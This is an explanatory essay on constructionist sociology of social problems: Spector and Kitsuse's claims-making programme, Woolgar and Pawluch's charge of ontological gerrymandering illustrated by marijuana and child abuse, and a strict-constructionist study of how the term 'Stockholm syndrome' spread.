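# Ontological gerrymandering and the dispute between strict and contextual constructionism, with its bearing on the sociology of AI risk

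## What sociologists mean by constructing a social problem

Constructionism, in the sociology of social problems, is the study of how people come to define something as a problem, including who complains, in what terms, to whom, and with what effect. It developed in North America in the 1970s as an alternative to objectivism, the view that a social problem is a harmful condition that exists whether or not anyone complains of it. Constructionists have since written about drinking, crime, child abuse and, lately, the dangers of artificial intelligence. For forty years they have also argued over how much a sociologist who studies a complaint may say about the condition itself. Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch started that argument in 1985 by charging constructionists with deciding, without saying so, which conditions were real. The strict and contextual schools formed largely in response.

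### Harm and complaint

Objectivism is close to common sense, and many textbooks teach it. Open Oregon's *Defining a Social Problem* gives the sociologist Anna Leon-Guerrero's definition of a social problem as any social condition or way of behaving that has "negative consequences" for people, society or the physical world. A sociologist who accepts this definition finds the condition, measures it, looks for its causes and perhaps proposes a remedy, much as an epidemiologist would.

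The definition is hard to apply because it is unclear how many people a condition must harm to count as a social problem. Best and Harris (2013) point out in *Making Sense of Social Problems* that a threshold of one percent of the population would require at least three million sufferers in the United States. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Opponents of same-sex marriage thought it undermined society, while supporters thought it steadied people's lives, and counting the people affected would not have settled the dispute. Even the word "social" is hard to apply. A flood looks like a natural event, but people decided where to put the levees and whether to allow building behind them.

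These difficulties don't refute objectivism. High blood pressure has no sharp natural threshold either, yet it still causes strokes. The difficulties do show that somebody has to judge what counts as a social problem, and it is fair to ask whose judgement goes into the definition. Schneider, in *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems*, follows this question through the history of the field. In 1943 C. Wright Mills showed that American textbook writers had been measuring "pathologies" against their own Protestant, middle-class and anti-urban preferences, though Schneider adds that Mills then did much the same with preferences of his own. Functionalists such as Robert Merton, who thought of society as a system whose parts keep it in order, replaced the open moralising with talk of "dysfunction". Schneider objects that they still had a moral preference, now for order and consensus,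 and that nobody could say how to recognise a dysfunction.

Richard Fuller and Richard Myers, writing in 1941, held that a condition becomes a social problem when enough people define it as one. But they kept the condition in the definition, and Kitsuse and Spector (1973), in *Toward a Sociology of Social Problems*, found the relation between "objective conditions" and "social problem" as ambiguous in Fuller and Myers's work as in Merton's. Malcolm Spector later told Caniglia and Recchi (2018), in *What use is social problems theory?*, that writers since the 1920s had repeated that social problems are what people think they are, but that each had drifted back to studying the conditions.

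### The programme of 1977

Spector, of McGill University, and John Kitsuse, of Northwestern University, began working together in a graduate seminar they taught in the early 1970s. The main result was the book *Constructing Social Problems* (1977), whose first sentence includes the provocative claim that "there is not and never has been a sociology of social problems". Sociologists had studied poverty and crime but, on Spector and Kitsuse's account, had not studied the process that turns such things into problems.

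Their remedy was to define a social problem as an activity, in which some people assert grievances and make demands about a putative condition and others respond. This is called claims-making, which means publicly asserting that a condition exists, is wrong and should be dealt with. Schneider quotes their list of its forms, which includes lawsuits, press conferences, boycotts, filling out forms and writing letters of protest.

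Suppose a shopkeeper writes to the town council that drunks gather in the square every Friday, break the law and frighten her customers, and that the police should clear them out. Constructionists call her letter a claim and call her a claims-maker. A professor of public health who sends the same council a table of figures is also a claims-maker, because the term applies whatever the speaker's standing. The putative condition is the drunkenness as the shopkeeper describes it, which is frequent, criminal and bad for trade. A doctor may describe the same men's drinking as an illness that calls for a clinic, and a minister may describe it as a sin that calls for counselling. Best and Harris use public drunkenness in this way to show that each definition brings its own cause and cure. A sociologist who studies the letters therefore has three putative conditions to compare, and she can compare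 them without observing the drinking itself.

The word "putative" is important in Spector and Kitsuse's definition. Prudence Rains, a student of Kitsuse's, explained in 1975 that it lets one speak of something "without commitment to its actuality". For example, the phrase "reactions to mental illness" assumes that somebody is ill, whereas "reactions that impute mental illness" does not. The point came out of an older problem in the study of deviance. Howard Becker had argued that groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people, yet he also wrote of the "secret deviant", whom nobody had caught. If the label makes the deviant, there cannot be a secret one. Spector and Kitsuse aimed to be more consistent than Becker. They held that claims are what make a social problem, which implies that a social problem nobody has noticed is a contradiction in terms.

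"Social problem" is a technical term here and does not mean suffering, so it is not callous to say that a condition nobody has publicly complained about is not a social problem. Schneider grants that some undesirable conditions have long histories but no record of public complaint, often because the people who live under them have no voice. He thinks sociologists should study these conditions, but that doing so is a different kind of sociology. Spector and Kitsuse drew the same line at the start of their book, between the sociology of organised crime and the sociology of the social problem of organised crime. A researcher needs to find out about gangsters for the first, and about hearings, newspaper campaigns and statutes for the second.

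Spector and Kitsuse asked about the viability of a claim instead of its validity. Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, explains viability as whether and how people keep a claim going over time and across different claimants. Spector and Kitsuse asked how claims-making becomes organised and discouraged asking why people take it up. To make case studies comparable, they sketched a four-stage "natural history", which Miller (2018) sets out in *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems*. First, claimants persuade others that their concern is justified. They then win an official response. Next, a new round of claims attacks that response. Finally, some claimants give up on the official bodies and build their own. In the town, the council hires wardens, residents complain that the wardens pick on the wrong people, and a few of them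 start a night patrol.

Miller also retells the worked example from the book. In the 1970s, members of the American Psychiatric Association and related groups were confronted with accusations that Soviet doctors were diagnosing political dissidents as mentally ill and hospitalizing them. The analyst asks how these groups came to take up the matter, what causes they named and what evidence they cited. The analyst need not decide whether the dissidents were sane. The case is a good test of the method because it is hard to stay neutral about such an accusation.

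### Three meanings of "constructed"

Someone who calls a town's drink problem "socially constructed" may mean that people came to define it as a problem through a social process. Residents had to notice the men on the benches, find words for what bothered them and persuade a council to listen. Spector and Kitsuse used the word in this way. The speaker may instead mean that social activity produced the drunkenness itself, for example because licensing rules empty every bar at the same hour or because the hostel has closed. Or the speaker may mean that the problem is not real and the shopkeeper has made it up.

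Only the last of these denies that the condition exists. Blaming the licensing rules for the drunkenness assumes that there is drunkenness, while tracing how the shopkeeper, the doctor and the minister arrived at their definitions leaves open what is happening in the square. The three claims are also distinct in the case of climate change. Human industry warms the planet, so social activity produced the condition. Public concern about it also had to be won, and Best and Harris suspect that many people in the world have still not heard of the problem, though they add that temperatures may change and wounds may be inflicted whether or not anyone notices. A person can hold both of these views, and neither supports denying the warming.

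Sociologists themselves fail to distinguish the meanings. Harris (2010), in *What Is Constructionism?*, separates "interpretive" constructionism, about the making of meanings, from "objective" constructionism, about the making of real states of affairs, and complains that authors use the same verbs for both. One of his family examples is a textbook's account of a lawyer too busy with a good cause for birthdays and family meals, who one day finds that her family is living its life without her. The textbook's author concludes that people must keep producing the relationships they want to have. Here, people produce or fail to produce an actual bond. Jaber Gubrium and James Holstein, by contrast, recorded a father and his 22-year-old son, who had schizophrenia, disagreeing in a support group. The father took the son's absences, silences and surliness to mean that he was more a stranger than a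 loving relative. The son took the same absences and silences as signs of love and of his struggle with the illness. Gubrium and Holstein say the two were constructing the meaning of the son's behaviour.

Readers often hear denial when sociologists call a problem constructed, partly because of the vocabulary. Harris lists "fabricating", "manufacturing" and "inventing" among the verbs that constructionists favour in their titles, and the dictionary senses of "putative" that Schneider quotes range from "reputed" to "imagined". As Best and Harris observe, people also tend to call a statement they trust information and one they distrust a mistake or a lie, so calling a statement a "claim" sounds like doubting it. Some writers do use "constructed" to mean that the alarm about a problem is false or exaggerated. This is debunking, and it needs evidence about the condition.

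Careful authors make this mistake too. The introduction to Best and Harris's collection notes that interpretations of immigration vary greatly and concludes that "there is no objective depiction of any single social problem in particular". That is a claim about what anyone can know, and differences of opinion do not establish it. Two witnesses may disagree about how many men were on the benches even though there was a definite number.

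### Agnosticism as a working rule

The 1977 programme requires agnosticism, which is more modest than that thesis. For the purposes of the study, the analyst refuses to say whether a claim is true. Someone who denies the shopkeeper's claim should give the council some evidence about the square, but the agnostic analyst needs none because she makes no statement about the square. She also may not describe the claim as "so-called" or "only a claim", since that would imply denial. The analyst may privately think that the shopkeeper is right, but she cannot use that opinion as a premise.

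Spector and Kitsuse adopted the rule partly because they objected to Merton's picture of "the sociologist as the conscience and protector of society", who corrects laypeople about their own moral judgements. The rule also makes the analyst ask the same questions about claims she finds absurd and claims she finds obvious. Stories of witchcraft moved the authorities of Salem to act in the late seventeenth century, but the police would dismiss them today. A sociologist can ask who spread those stories, who vouched for them and who had the power to act on them. Asking the same questions about warnings of drunk driving may show her that sound warnings also need people to promote them.

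Schneider answers critics who take agnosticism for a denial of reality by saying that Spector and Kitsuse were choosing their data and did not address what exists. He notes that quantitative sociologists routinely leave out the processes by which people make meaning, and that their theories and methods allow them to do so. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a survey researcher who leaves out meanings can get a wrong answer if meanings influenced the results. An omission is harmless when the conclusion does not depend on it, and this has to be checked study by study.

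The rule is also hard to keep. Best and Harris write that a constructionist does not want to rule on the truth of a statement, "or at least, not until later on in the analysis", and they concede that a later ruling means stepping outside the framework or letting an objectivist concern into it. Spector prefers to avoid that step, and advises young researchers to keep any work on the causes of a condition separate from their work on how people define it. But he also warns them, quoting Rains, that a decision about what people are reacting to tends to become a judgment on whether the reaction is warranted. If a sociologist publishes a history of the complaints about the square without describing the square itself, the wine merchants may quote her against the complainants.

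Agnosticism is hardest to maintain about the causes of claims. According to Schneider, Spector and Kitsuse would not allow conditions as causes of claims, and they thought the usual assumption that harm produces complaint was empirically flawed. People who suffered for a long time without complaining partly support their view. Such cases show that a bad condition is not enough to produce a complaint, but not that it never helps to produce one. An analyst abandons this agnosticism by saying either that a belief spread because it was true or that its truth had nothing to do with its spread.

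Constructionists disagree about whether an analyst can explain a belief socially without taking a position on the thing believed. Description raises this difficulty less, which may be one reason Spector and Kitsuse preferred "how" questions to "why" questions. But suppose that letters to the council about drinking in a square triple in a year, and a sociologist attributes the increase to a new residents' association with a good secretary. Readers will want to know whether the square also got worse that year. Answering would mean taking a position on the drinking, but if the sociologist declines to answer, readers can't tell how much of the increase was due to the secretary, even if the letters are described well.

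## Marijuana and child abuse: the 1985 charge of ontological gerrymandering

A sociologist who attributes the tripling of letters to the residents' association has to assume that the square did not get much worse that year. Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch argued in the journal *Social Problems* in 1985 that constructionists routinely made this kind of assumption. These sociologists studied the complaints and claimed to take no position on the condition itself, but their explanations depended on it having stayed the same. Woolgar and Pawluch called this ontological gerrymandering. An ontology is an account of what exists, and politicians gerrymander when they draw voting districts so that their own side wins. Woolgar and Pawluch charged that constructionists drew the boundary between what they doubted and what they took as real wherever their argument needed it, and did not defend it.

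Woolgar, a British sociologist, came to the study of social problems from the sociology of science. He had just published *Laboratory Life* (1979), a book with Bruno Latour on the social construction of scientific facts, and he was a visiting professor at McGill from 1979 to 1981. Spector was on sabbatical, so Woolgar taught Spector's undergraduate course on social problems, a subject that British sociologists did not teach as a separate field. Pawluch, then a graduate student, was his teaching assistant. While preparing the course, Woolgar recognised in the constructionist literature a weakness that he had begun to criticise in his own field.

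### The usual shape of the explanation

Christensen's doctoral thesis, *The Seductive Claim* (2009), which Pawluch supervised, describes the pattern that Woolgar and Pawluch found. The analyst picks a condition or a kind of behaviour, reviews several definitions of it, often from different dates, and states or implies that the condition stayed the same. She then concludes that the definitions varied for social reasons, and looks for those reasons in professions, interests or political movements.

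The reasoning is sound in form. If the response to a condition depends on the condition and on the society that responds, and the condition stays the same, then any change in the response must come from society. An experimenter reasons the same way when she keeps the temperature fixed and varies the pressure, but she can measure the temperature, while the constructionist has promised not to measure the condition. Spector and Kitsuse had written, in a passage that Christensen quotes, that "the significance of objective conditions for us is the assertions made about them". An analyst who says that the condition did not change is making her own assertion about it. She need not say that marijuana is harmless or that beating injures children, but she is at least saying that the condition was the same in one decade as in another, which is the constancy assumption.

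Some constructionists use a variant, which Puddephatt (2021) illustrates in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?* with car crashes and teenage drinking. The analyst points out that the trend does not match the alarm, for instance that crashes are falling while people describe them as a growing problem. She now asserts that the condition has changed instead of staying constant, but she is still making a claim about the condition itself, and without that claim she has no reason to look for a social cause of the alarm.

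The assumption that a condition stayed constant is easier to accept when people disagree about it at the same time. The shopkeeper, the doctor and the minister were looking at the same men on the same Friday, so an analyst who compares their letters assumes only that there was one set of men. Constancy over decades is a much larger assumption for drugs, and larger still for AI systems that change within months.

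Even if a condition did stay the same, readers may conclude too much from that. A constant condition cannot explain why complaints began in a particular year, but it may be a large part of why anyone complained at all. Similarly, oxygen does not explain why a house burned on one day rather than the day before, but the house could not have burned without it.

### Marijuana

The example that commentators cite most readily comes from Spector and Kitsuse themselves. In *Constructing Social Problems* they observed that claims and policy about marijuana had changed over the years. In outline, they argued that people defined marijuana in one way and later in another, that marijuana did not change, and that the change must therefore have come from the people defining it. The second step, the constancy assumption, is a statement about a plant and its effects on people who smoke it, which is the kind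 of statement Spector and Kitsuse had told other sociologists to leave alone. They could not borrow it from a pharmacologist either, because by their own definition a pharmacologist would be one more claims-maker.

The statement may also be false. Puddephatt points out that growers turned to hydroponics and worked to raise the content of THC, the compound that produces most of the high, and that some marijuana was laced with other drugs. He thinks the drug probably did change, and that policy makers and health authorities may have had more reason to worry. Woolgar has since accepted that such claims weaken the example somewhat.

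Spector and Kitsuse, however, published in 1977 and were discussing earlier decades. Marijuana may have changed little in the period they had in mind, even if growers have made it much stronger since, so its later potency does not refute what they wrote. It does make the statement unsafe to repeat, yet sociologists have gone on repeating it. A post on the sociology site The Society Pages, written after a Pew survey found for the first time that most Americans favoured legalisation, acknowledges "some notable genetic and cultivation advances" but states in the same sentence that marijuana "has changed relatively little in the last forty years". That could be true of the plant even if the dose users get has changed a lot.

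A stronger drug does not help the rival explanation much, however. If potency had been driving opinion, Americans should have grown warier as marijuana grew stronger, but they grew more tolerant. A sociologist who wants to explain the shift in opinion socially therefore has a better case if she admits that marijuana changed than if she assumes it did not. She needs only the weaker premise that the drug did not change in a way that would explain the shift. She still has not ruled out that people learned the drug was less dangerous than officials had told them, which would be a change in knowledge. And because she has had to bring in evidence about marijuana, she is no longer studying claims alone.

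Puddephatt offers a more radical objection on behalf of Latour, who went on to develop actor-network theory, which treats instruments and substances, as well as people, as members of the networks through which facts come about. Over the decades, many people came to see marijuana as a public nuisance, and it became part of rebellious musical and political movements and a subject of medical research. On Puddephatt's account, Latour would likely say that marijuana itself had changed because its connections had. On this view the constancy assumption is false in every case, since any change in how people respond to a thing alters its connections. I find it hard to see what this objection achieves. If the change in response is the change in marijuana, neither can explain the other, and we still don't know whether the drug was any stronger.

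### Child abuse

Woolgar and Pawluch took another example from Stephen Pfohl's 1977 study of the "discovery" of child abuse. As Puddephatt summarises it, Pfohl held that child beating had gone on unchanged for a very long time, and that doctors began to turn it into a clinical problem called child abuse only by the 1950s. He explained the timing by the positions of different kinds of doctor. Physicians who knew the parents were too close to them to get involved in domestic and legal trouble. Paediatric radiologists, paediatricians and psychiatrists had no such ties, and their professions stood to gain from the subject. They also presented their work as medical research, which let them avoid the legal barriers that would have kept others quiet.

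The constancy assumption here is that child beating had not changed. Pfohl needs it to rule out the possibility that doctors noticed more beaten children in the 1950s because parents were beating more of them.

Puddephatt objects that the radiologists also had X-ray machines, which let them see lasting physical damage, while psychiatrists and paediatricians could describe lasting psychological damage from their case studies. He argues that "child beating" names an act, whereas "child abuse" also covers its hidden effects, so the newer term is more than a new label for an unchanged thing.

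This undermines Pfohl's inference but not his premise, since parents may have beaten their children as often in 1930 as in 1955. A response to a condition can change because the condition changed, because society changed, or because people acquired better evidence about a condition that was there all along. Showing that the condition stayed constant rules out only the first of these explanations.

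X-ray films do not show who caused an injury, however. A healed fracture in an infant's arm could come from a fall, so somebody had to infer a blow and be willing to say who had struck the child. Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, notes that the X-ray literature already contained a "syndrome" that no one had dared to attribute to parents beating their babies. In 1961 a group of paediatricians in Denver, led by C. H. Kempe, announced "the battered child syndrome", and they published on it in 1962 with the authority of the American Medical Association behind them. Pfohl's explanation is strongest on this delay between seeing the fractures and accusing the parents. X-rays help to explain how doctors could prove the accusation, while the freedom of certain specialists helps to explain who made it. Weighing the two would require finding out how long radiologists had had such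 films before they spoke up, which is a question about medical evidence as well as about claims.

Hacking, a philosopher, also gives reason to doubt that child abuse was a single thing that stayed constant. He argues that it is not just Victorian "cruelty to children" under another name, although many acts fall under both descriptions. Victorian reformers associated cruelty with the poor and did not treat the cruel parent as a special kind of sick person. The Denver doctors and their allies presented abuse as an illness found equally in all classes. Victorian courts dealt with many sexual offences against children under other statutes, and nobody called them cruelty.

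The new category also changed. Kempe's group began with children of three and under. They later said that they had deliberately avoided "physical abuse" as a general label because they feared that conservative colleagues would not accept it. The category soon included older children, and in 1971 Florence Rush, speaking at a feminist conference in New York, grouped sexual abuse with physical abuse. An analyst who says that "it" remained the same while the label changed therefore needs to explain what "it" is. Pfohl can reply that he means blows to children, which is a reasonable answer for the years around 1960. But by 1977, when he published, people were using "child abuse" to mean much more than that.

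Hacking avoids some of this trouble by separating the idea of child abuse from the behaviour. He is content for people to call the history of the idea, which arose at a particular time and place, a story of social construction. But he states flatly that a great many real cases of abuse occurred before anyone had the idea. He therefore makes the same kind of distinction that Woolgar and Pawluch criticised, but he makes it openly and gives reasons.

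Hacking's history also contains an argument for construction that does not need the constancy assumption. American politicians kept child abuse separate from poverty. Walter Mondale, who led the drive for national legislation, insisted that "This is a political problem, not a poverty problem", and Hacking thinks that liberals and conservatives could agree on the subject only as long as social issues did not arise. Yet he cites a study of deaths from abuse and neglect which found that the children who die are the poor ones. X-rays gave no reason to leave poverty out of the category, so its omission calls for a political explanation whether or not the rate of beating ever changed. The argument still relies on the finding about who dies, but Hacking names the study, so a critic can check it.

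For sexual abuse, we even have some evidence about the condition before the response. Alfred Kinsey's 1953 report on women found that 24 percent had had experiences as girls that Hacking says we would now call sexual abuse. Another researcher, Landis, reported rates of 30 percent for males and 35 percent for females in 1956. Hacking dates the acknowledged social problem to after 1975. These figures do not establish that the rate was level for twenty years, and Kinsey did not think the experiences were necessarily harmful. But the information had been in print for two decades before the public took it up, so new evidence is a much less plausible explanation for the response here than it is for broken bones.

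### Three aims and an older quarrel

Woolgar had already made a similar criticism of the sociology of science. In the 1970s David Bloor and others launched the "strong programme", whose followers explained true and false scientific beliefs by the same kinds of social causes, often the scientists' interests. In a 1981 paper Woolgar objected that they treated scientific knowledge as a social construction but interests as plain facts. He later wrote that they wanted to have their ontological cake and eat it. He thanked Spector in the 1981 paper for his help, so the two fields were already in contact.

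The 1981 criticism also applies to Pfohl's account of the doctors' professional interests, which the argument over X-rays does not address. Pfohl treats the diagnosis of child abuse as constructed by doctors, but he treats their professional interests as given. A radiologist might well say that she spoke up because the child had four healed fractures. To answer that she was really serving the standing of her specialty, the analyst needs evidence of her motives, which are harder to observe than fractures. Constructionists who accepted Woolgar and Pawluch's point about conditions have not always noticed that it also applies to social causes.

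Puddephatt separates three aims in the 1985 paper. First, Woolgar and Pawluch wanted to describe how constructionists build a persuasive argument. They called this an "ethnography of argument" because they would study sociologists' habits as an anthropologist studies a village's customs. Second, they wanted to point out that these habits involve an inconsistency about what is real. Third, they raised the possibility that anyone who argues about the social world has to manage such inconsistencies as a practical necessity. Near the end they asked, "What would an argument free from ontological gerrymandering look like?"

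Puddephatt observes that most critics took up only the inconsistency. This is understandable, since people who feel accused of an error usually want to defend themselves or correct it. But this focus changes what would count as a good reply. If constructionists have merely been careless, they can stop saying that marijuana stayed the same. If every social explanation must leave something unquestioned, a study that drops the constancy assumption will still take something else for granted, perhaps a profession's interests, and pointing this out is not enough to criticize the study.

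### The first replies

Several sociologists replied to the charge in 1985. Christensen reports that Joseph Schneider defended agnosticism as a working rule that leaves the analyst free to believe in real phenomena. This defense does not cover studies that break the rule, because a sociologist who writes that marijuana remained constant has taken a position on marijuana itself. Schneider has kept his view, and in a later chapter he still calls Spector and Kitsuse's approach "the most analytically sound conceptualization of the last century" and links it to science studies and Latour.

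Joseph Gusfield, who had written a well-known book on drinking and driving, was less worried. He agreed that most constructionists take an objective world for granted, and he saw nothing wrong with analysts using what they know to dispute a claim. Some facts, he wrote, are "so radiant that they shine unaided" through the fog of talk. He admitted that this was logically inconsistent with the premise that truth is a matter of definition, but he thought the inconsistency minor and called the concern with gerrymandering a "preoccupation with the logic of theory". He cared more that constructionists teach people to question facts they had taken for granted.

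Gusfield is right that a study can be valuable despite a flaw in its theory. His appeal to radiant facts is less convincing, at least in these two cases. It took chemical tests to find out how strong marijuana was, and fractures that any radiologist can now see on a film did not lead doctors to accuse parents until some doctors were ready to do so. A fact may look radiant to an analyst because earlier claims-makers won the argument about it. If so, appealing to obvious facts will favour the claims that succeeded, which are the ones a constructionist most needs to examine.

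Pfohl, whose own study was being examined, also replied that year, as did Lawrence Hazelrigg. Woolgar and Pawluch followed with a rejoinder, *How Shall We Move Beyond Constructivism?* Woolgar has since cited it for the point that he and Pawluch had not set out simply to scold their colleagues for a mistake, because that would imply they knew a better way.

The sociologist Andrew Abbott takes a less generous view of the motives behind the paper. He sees it as an example of what he calls fractionation, in which theorists make room for themselves by adopting the most extreme position available, partly out of intellectual virtue and partly out of self-righteousness. Puddephatt partly agrees, but he thinks the paper put an old problem in a new way and forced constructionists to defend their methods. Abbott's point does not settle much, because Woolgar and Pawluch's motives have no bearing on whether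 marijuana changed.

### An unavoidable practice

In 2022 Woolgar looked back on the paper, which had by then been cited more than 900 times, and concluded that ontological gerrymandering is unavoidable because every sociological analysis applies scepticism selectively. He thought it a mistake to look for a solution and argued that sociologists should instead consider what to make of the practice. He recommended what he calls strident agnosticism, the determined refusal to accept any one definition of a thing as final. He meant this as an attitude to aspire to, not a method with a guaranteed result, and he denied that it amounts to sitting on the fence, since refusing every accepted definition can take courage.

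Many in Woolgar's own field, the sociology of science, went further and came to think that "the social" was as much a construction as science was. When Latour and Woolgar reissued *Laboratory Life* in 1986, they dropped the word "social" from its subtitle. A sociologist who follows them can no longer end a study of marijuana or child abuse by naming the social forces responsible, because she would then have to ask how those forces came to count as real. Woolgar values this open-endedness for the new questions it prompts. But she may never explain why doctors acted in 1961 and not in 1931, which many readers want to know.

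If every analyst is guilty, the charge also cannot distinguish good studies from bad ones. In his chapter, Hacking says that child abuse is real and that satanic ritual abuse, the subject of a scare in Britain around 1990, is not. He clearly treats one condition as fact and the other as mere claim, but he rests this on an official British investigation led by Jean La Fontaine. Over six years, the investigators examined every public allegation of satanic abuse in the country and found no evidence to support any of them. The inquiry gives a critic evidence to dispute, which a bare statement that the condition "remained constant" does not. Even if Woolgar is right that nobody can avoid drawing a line between fact and claim, it still matters a good deal whether analysts defend where they draw it. Puddephatt instead proposes that analysts suspend judgement only on points that people actively dispute.

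Four audit questions make these differences visible, and anyone can put them to a constructionist study. Pfohl's serves to show how they work.

1. What does the analyst treat as a claim? Pfohl treats the diagnosis of child abuse this way, and by putting "discovery" in quotation marks he casts doubt on the idea that doctors simply found something.
2. What does the analyst treat as fact? Pfohl takes it as fact that parents had long beaten their children in much the same way, and that radiologists and their allies had freedom and interests that other doctors lacked.
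3. What defends the line between the two? Old records of beaten children would support the statement that beating is ancient. Only something like a count over time would support the statement that it had not become more common, and evidence about the doctors' motives would have to support the rest.
4. Does the conclusion depend on where the line falls? Pfohl's explanation of the timing does, because a rise in beating or the arrival of better evidence could also account for it. His observation that some doctors were freer than others to accuse parents would survive either discovery.

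## Stockholm syndrome: how far an analyst can study claims alone

A sociologist can avoid Pfohl's difficulty by refusing to say how often parents beat their children, now or in the past, and writing only about what doctors, politicians and reporters said on the subject. This is strict constructionism, in which the analyst studies claims alone and makes no statement about the conditions they describe. Critics added the word "strict", and Schneider thinks the position is simply what Spector and Kitsuse asked for in 1977. He considers their remark about marijuana a slip, finds another in their comments on tonsils, and admits to the same mistake in his own work of the time. But he denies that errors in following a rule count against the rule.

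If he is right, constructionists can answer the 1985 charge by being more careful. Dorothy Pawluch, who had helped to bring the charge, tried to do this in a 2012 study of the term "Stockholm syndrome", written with Michael Adorjan, Tony Christensen and Benjamin Kelly. Few people knew better than she did what it had to avoid, so the study is a good test of how far an analyst can get by studying claims alone.

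### From conditions to categories

By 2012 strict analysts had a revised vocabulary. In *Vernacular Constituents of Moral Discourse* (1993), written partly in response to Woolgar and Pawluch, Peter Ibarra and his former teacher Kitsuse argued that the phrase "putative condition" had caused confusion and proposed "condition-category" instead. A condition-category is a term people themselves use for the kind of thing they are complaining about, such as "child abuse", "drink problem" or "Stockholm syndrome".

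In the older phrase, "putative" qualifies "condition", so an analyst who writes about a putative condition for fifty pages may come to picture a condition behind the talk. She can then ask whether it grew, shrank or stayed the same, as Spector and Kitsuse did with marijuana. She isn't tempted to do this with a category, because she can look in documents for its first recorded use, the people who use it, rival terms, and the range of cases to which people apply it. Nobody can sensibly say that the category stayed the same while its use changed, because the category consists of how people use it.

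An analyst who thinks in terms of conditions may start to wonder whether "drunks" or "alcoholics" is the right word for the men on the benches in the crowded town square. An analyst who thinks in terms of categories asks what each letter writer can request by using their chosen word, and what happens when both letters reach the same committee.

Ibarra and Kitsuse therefore turned to the vernacular, or ordinary speech, and especially to the rhetorical forms people use to make and resist complaints. They called these forms resources because any competent speaker can draw on them. They meant this shift to keep the analyst's attention on how people argue, so that she would not need to give her own account of what they were arguing about.

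Strict analysts apply the same treatment to motives and values. Schneider recalls that Spector and Kitsuse, following a 1940 essay by C. Wright Mills, treated values as words people use to defend their claims, rather than as forces that make people act. Strict analysts also treat "conditions", "context" and "rules" as terms that belong to the people under study, and record how those people use them. Applied to Pfohl's study, this approach covers the radiologists' professional interests as well as the rate of beating. If a family doctor accused radiologists of building an empire, the analyst could report the accusation but not adopt it as her explanation.

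Strict constructionism therefore answers more of the 1985 criticism than just the part about marijuana. It also rules out most of the explanations that constructionists had offered, since an analyst who can't appeal to changes in a condition or to the interests of a profession can say little about why anything happened when it did.

### A bank siege and a diagnosis

The term "Stockholm syndrome" comes from a bank robbery. Strentz, who worked for the FBI's academy, described it for the FBI in *Law Enforcement Policy and Ego Defenses of the Hostage*. On 23 August 1973, a man with a submachine gun opened fire in the Sveriges Kreditbank in Stockholm, beginning a 131-hour siege in which four young people were held hostage. According to *the history of stockholm syndrome* (2013), a blog post summarising a BBC article, the gunman was Jan-Erik Olsson, a 32-year-old career criminal, and a former prison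 mate later joined him. By the end, the hostages had formed some kind of positive relationship with the two men. Nils Bejerot, a criminologist and psychiatrist, reportedly coined the phrase, and the psychiatrist Frank Ochberg later defined the syndrome for the FBI and Scotland Yard.

Specialists have not settled how often hostages react like this or how much it matters when they do. Police Chief Magazine's *The Stockholm Syndrome Revisited*, published some thirty years after the siege, notes that researchers had done relatively little rigorous testing of their assumptions. A sociologist with no training in psychiatry therefore has reason to leave open whether the syndrome exists, whatever their theory of social problems.

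Adorjan and his co-authors did leave it open. According to Puddephatt, who admires their article and is the source for what follows, they wanted to know how a term for hostages who irrationally defend their captors came to be applied to battered women, abused children, prostitutes, cult members and even pets. They searched Factiva and LexisNexis, two large databases of news and other texts, and charted how often the phrase appeared. They found that it had spread through the psychiatric and criminological literature before moving into areas far from hostage-taking. Constructionists call it domain expansion when people apply an established category to new kinds of case.

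Graham, Rawlings and Rimini (1988) made one of these moves in *Survivors of Terror*, which proposed that battered women's psychological reactions are best explained by their being trapped in a situation much like that of hostages. They expected both groups to bond with the person who held them and to turn against outsiders who tried to help. The chapter appeared in a collection of feminist work on wife abuse, so people who sided with the women were among those who brought the term into that field.

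Adorjan and his colleagues also studied how people use the term in arguments. Their chief example is Yvonne Ridley, whom the Taliban held captive and who later converted to Islam. Ridley complained that critics who could not understand why a Western woman would reject Western values had attacked her instead, and that "the easiest thing they can come up with is Stockholm Syndrome". From her case and others, the four sociologists concluded that people use the term to neutralise, pre-empt or remove arguments they disagree with. They called the term a vernacular resource, as Ibarra and Kitsuse's programme would suggest.

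The finding is plausible because a critic who thinks Ridley's conversion was a mistake has to answer her reasons for it, while one who thinks she has Stockholm syndrome can treat those reasons as symptoms. If she defends her new faith with vigour, he can take that as a further sign of the illness, so very little she says can count in her favour.

### The audit

Adorjan and his colleagues treat every assertion about the syndrome itself as a claim, including the psychiatrists' statement that it exists, the comparison between battered women and hostages, and the suggestion that Ridley had it. They do not say whether anyone has ever suffered from it. In this respect they are much more consistent than Pfohl.

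The four authors treat much else as fact. Puddephatt lists their statements that the term originated in Sweden, that it spread in a certain order, that the charts show its growth, and that people in many settings use it for the same purpose. He calls all of these objective claims, and he thinks they are the best parts of the article. Even the origin story could simply be mistaken. According to Puddephatt, they date the term to 1974, although the siege was over by the end of August 1973. Both dates can be right, since a name may come months after the event, but checking would mean looking up the term's early uses.

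An analyst has a fairly strong case for treating the spread of the term as fact, because any reader can run the same search. But databases often hold more publications for recent years than for older ones, so the raw number of mentions can rise for almost any phrase, and the analyst needs to compare it with the total number of articles. A search for the phrase will also miss people who express the same idea in other words. *The Myth of "Stockholm Syndrome" and other labels* (2016), a post on an advocacy blog for victims of abuse, lists "traumatic bonding", "learned helplessness" and "battered women's syndrome" among the related terms. This omission matters only if the analyst wants to describe the history of the idea rather than the phrase.

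The thesis about how people use the term needs a different kind of evidence. Ridley's complaint shows that one target of the label felt critics were using it to avoid answering her. To show that people generally use it this way, an analyst would have to read a fair sample of passages that use the term and count how often the writer goes on to report what the hostage, wife or convert said. The sample would also need to include routine cases, such as a psychiatrist's report on a released hostage who has no view that anybody wants to suppress.

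The description of how the term spread does not depend on leaving the syndrome in doubt. If psychiatrists settled whether the syndrome was real, that would not change how often newspapers had printed the phrase. It is harder to tell whether the conclusion depends on that doubt.

The thesis that the term discounts what people say is less secure, because it can mean two things. It may mean that listeners who accept the label stop weighing the speaker's reasons, which could be true even if the label is correct. A court may disregard a witness because he has been diagnosed with dementia, whether or not the diagnosis is right. An analyst can study such effects without taking a position on the illness.

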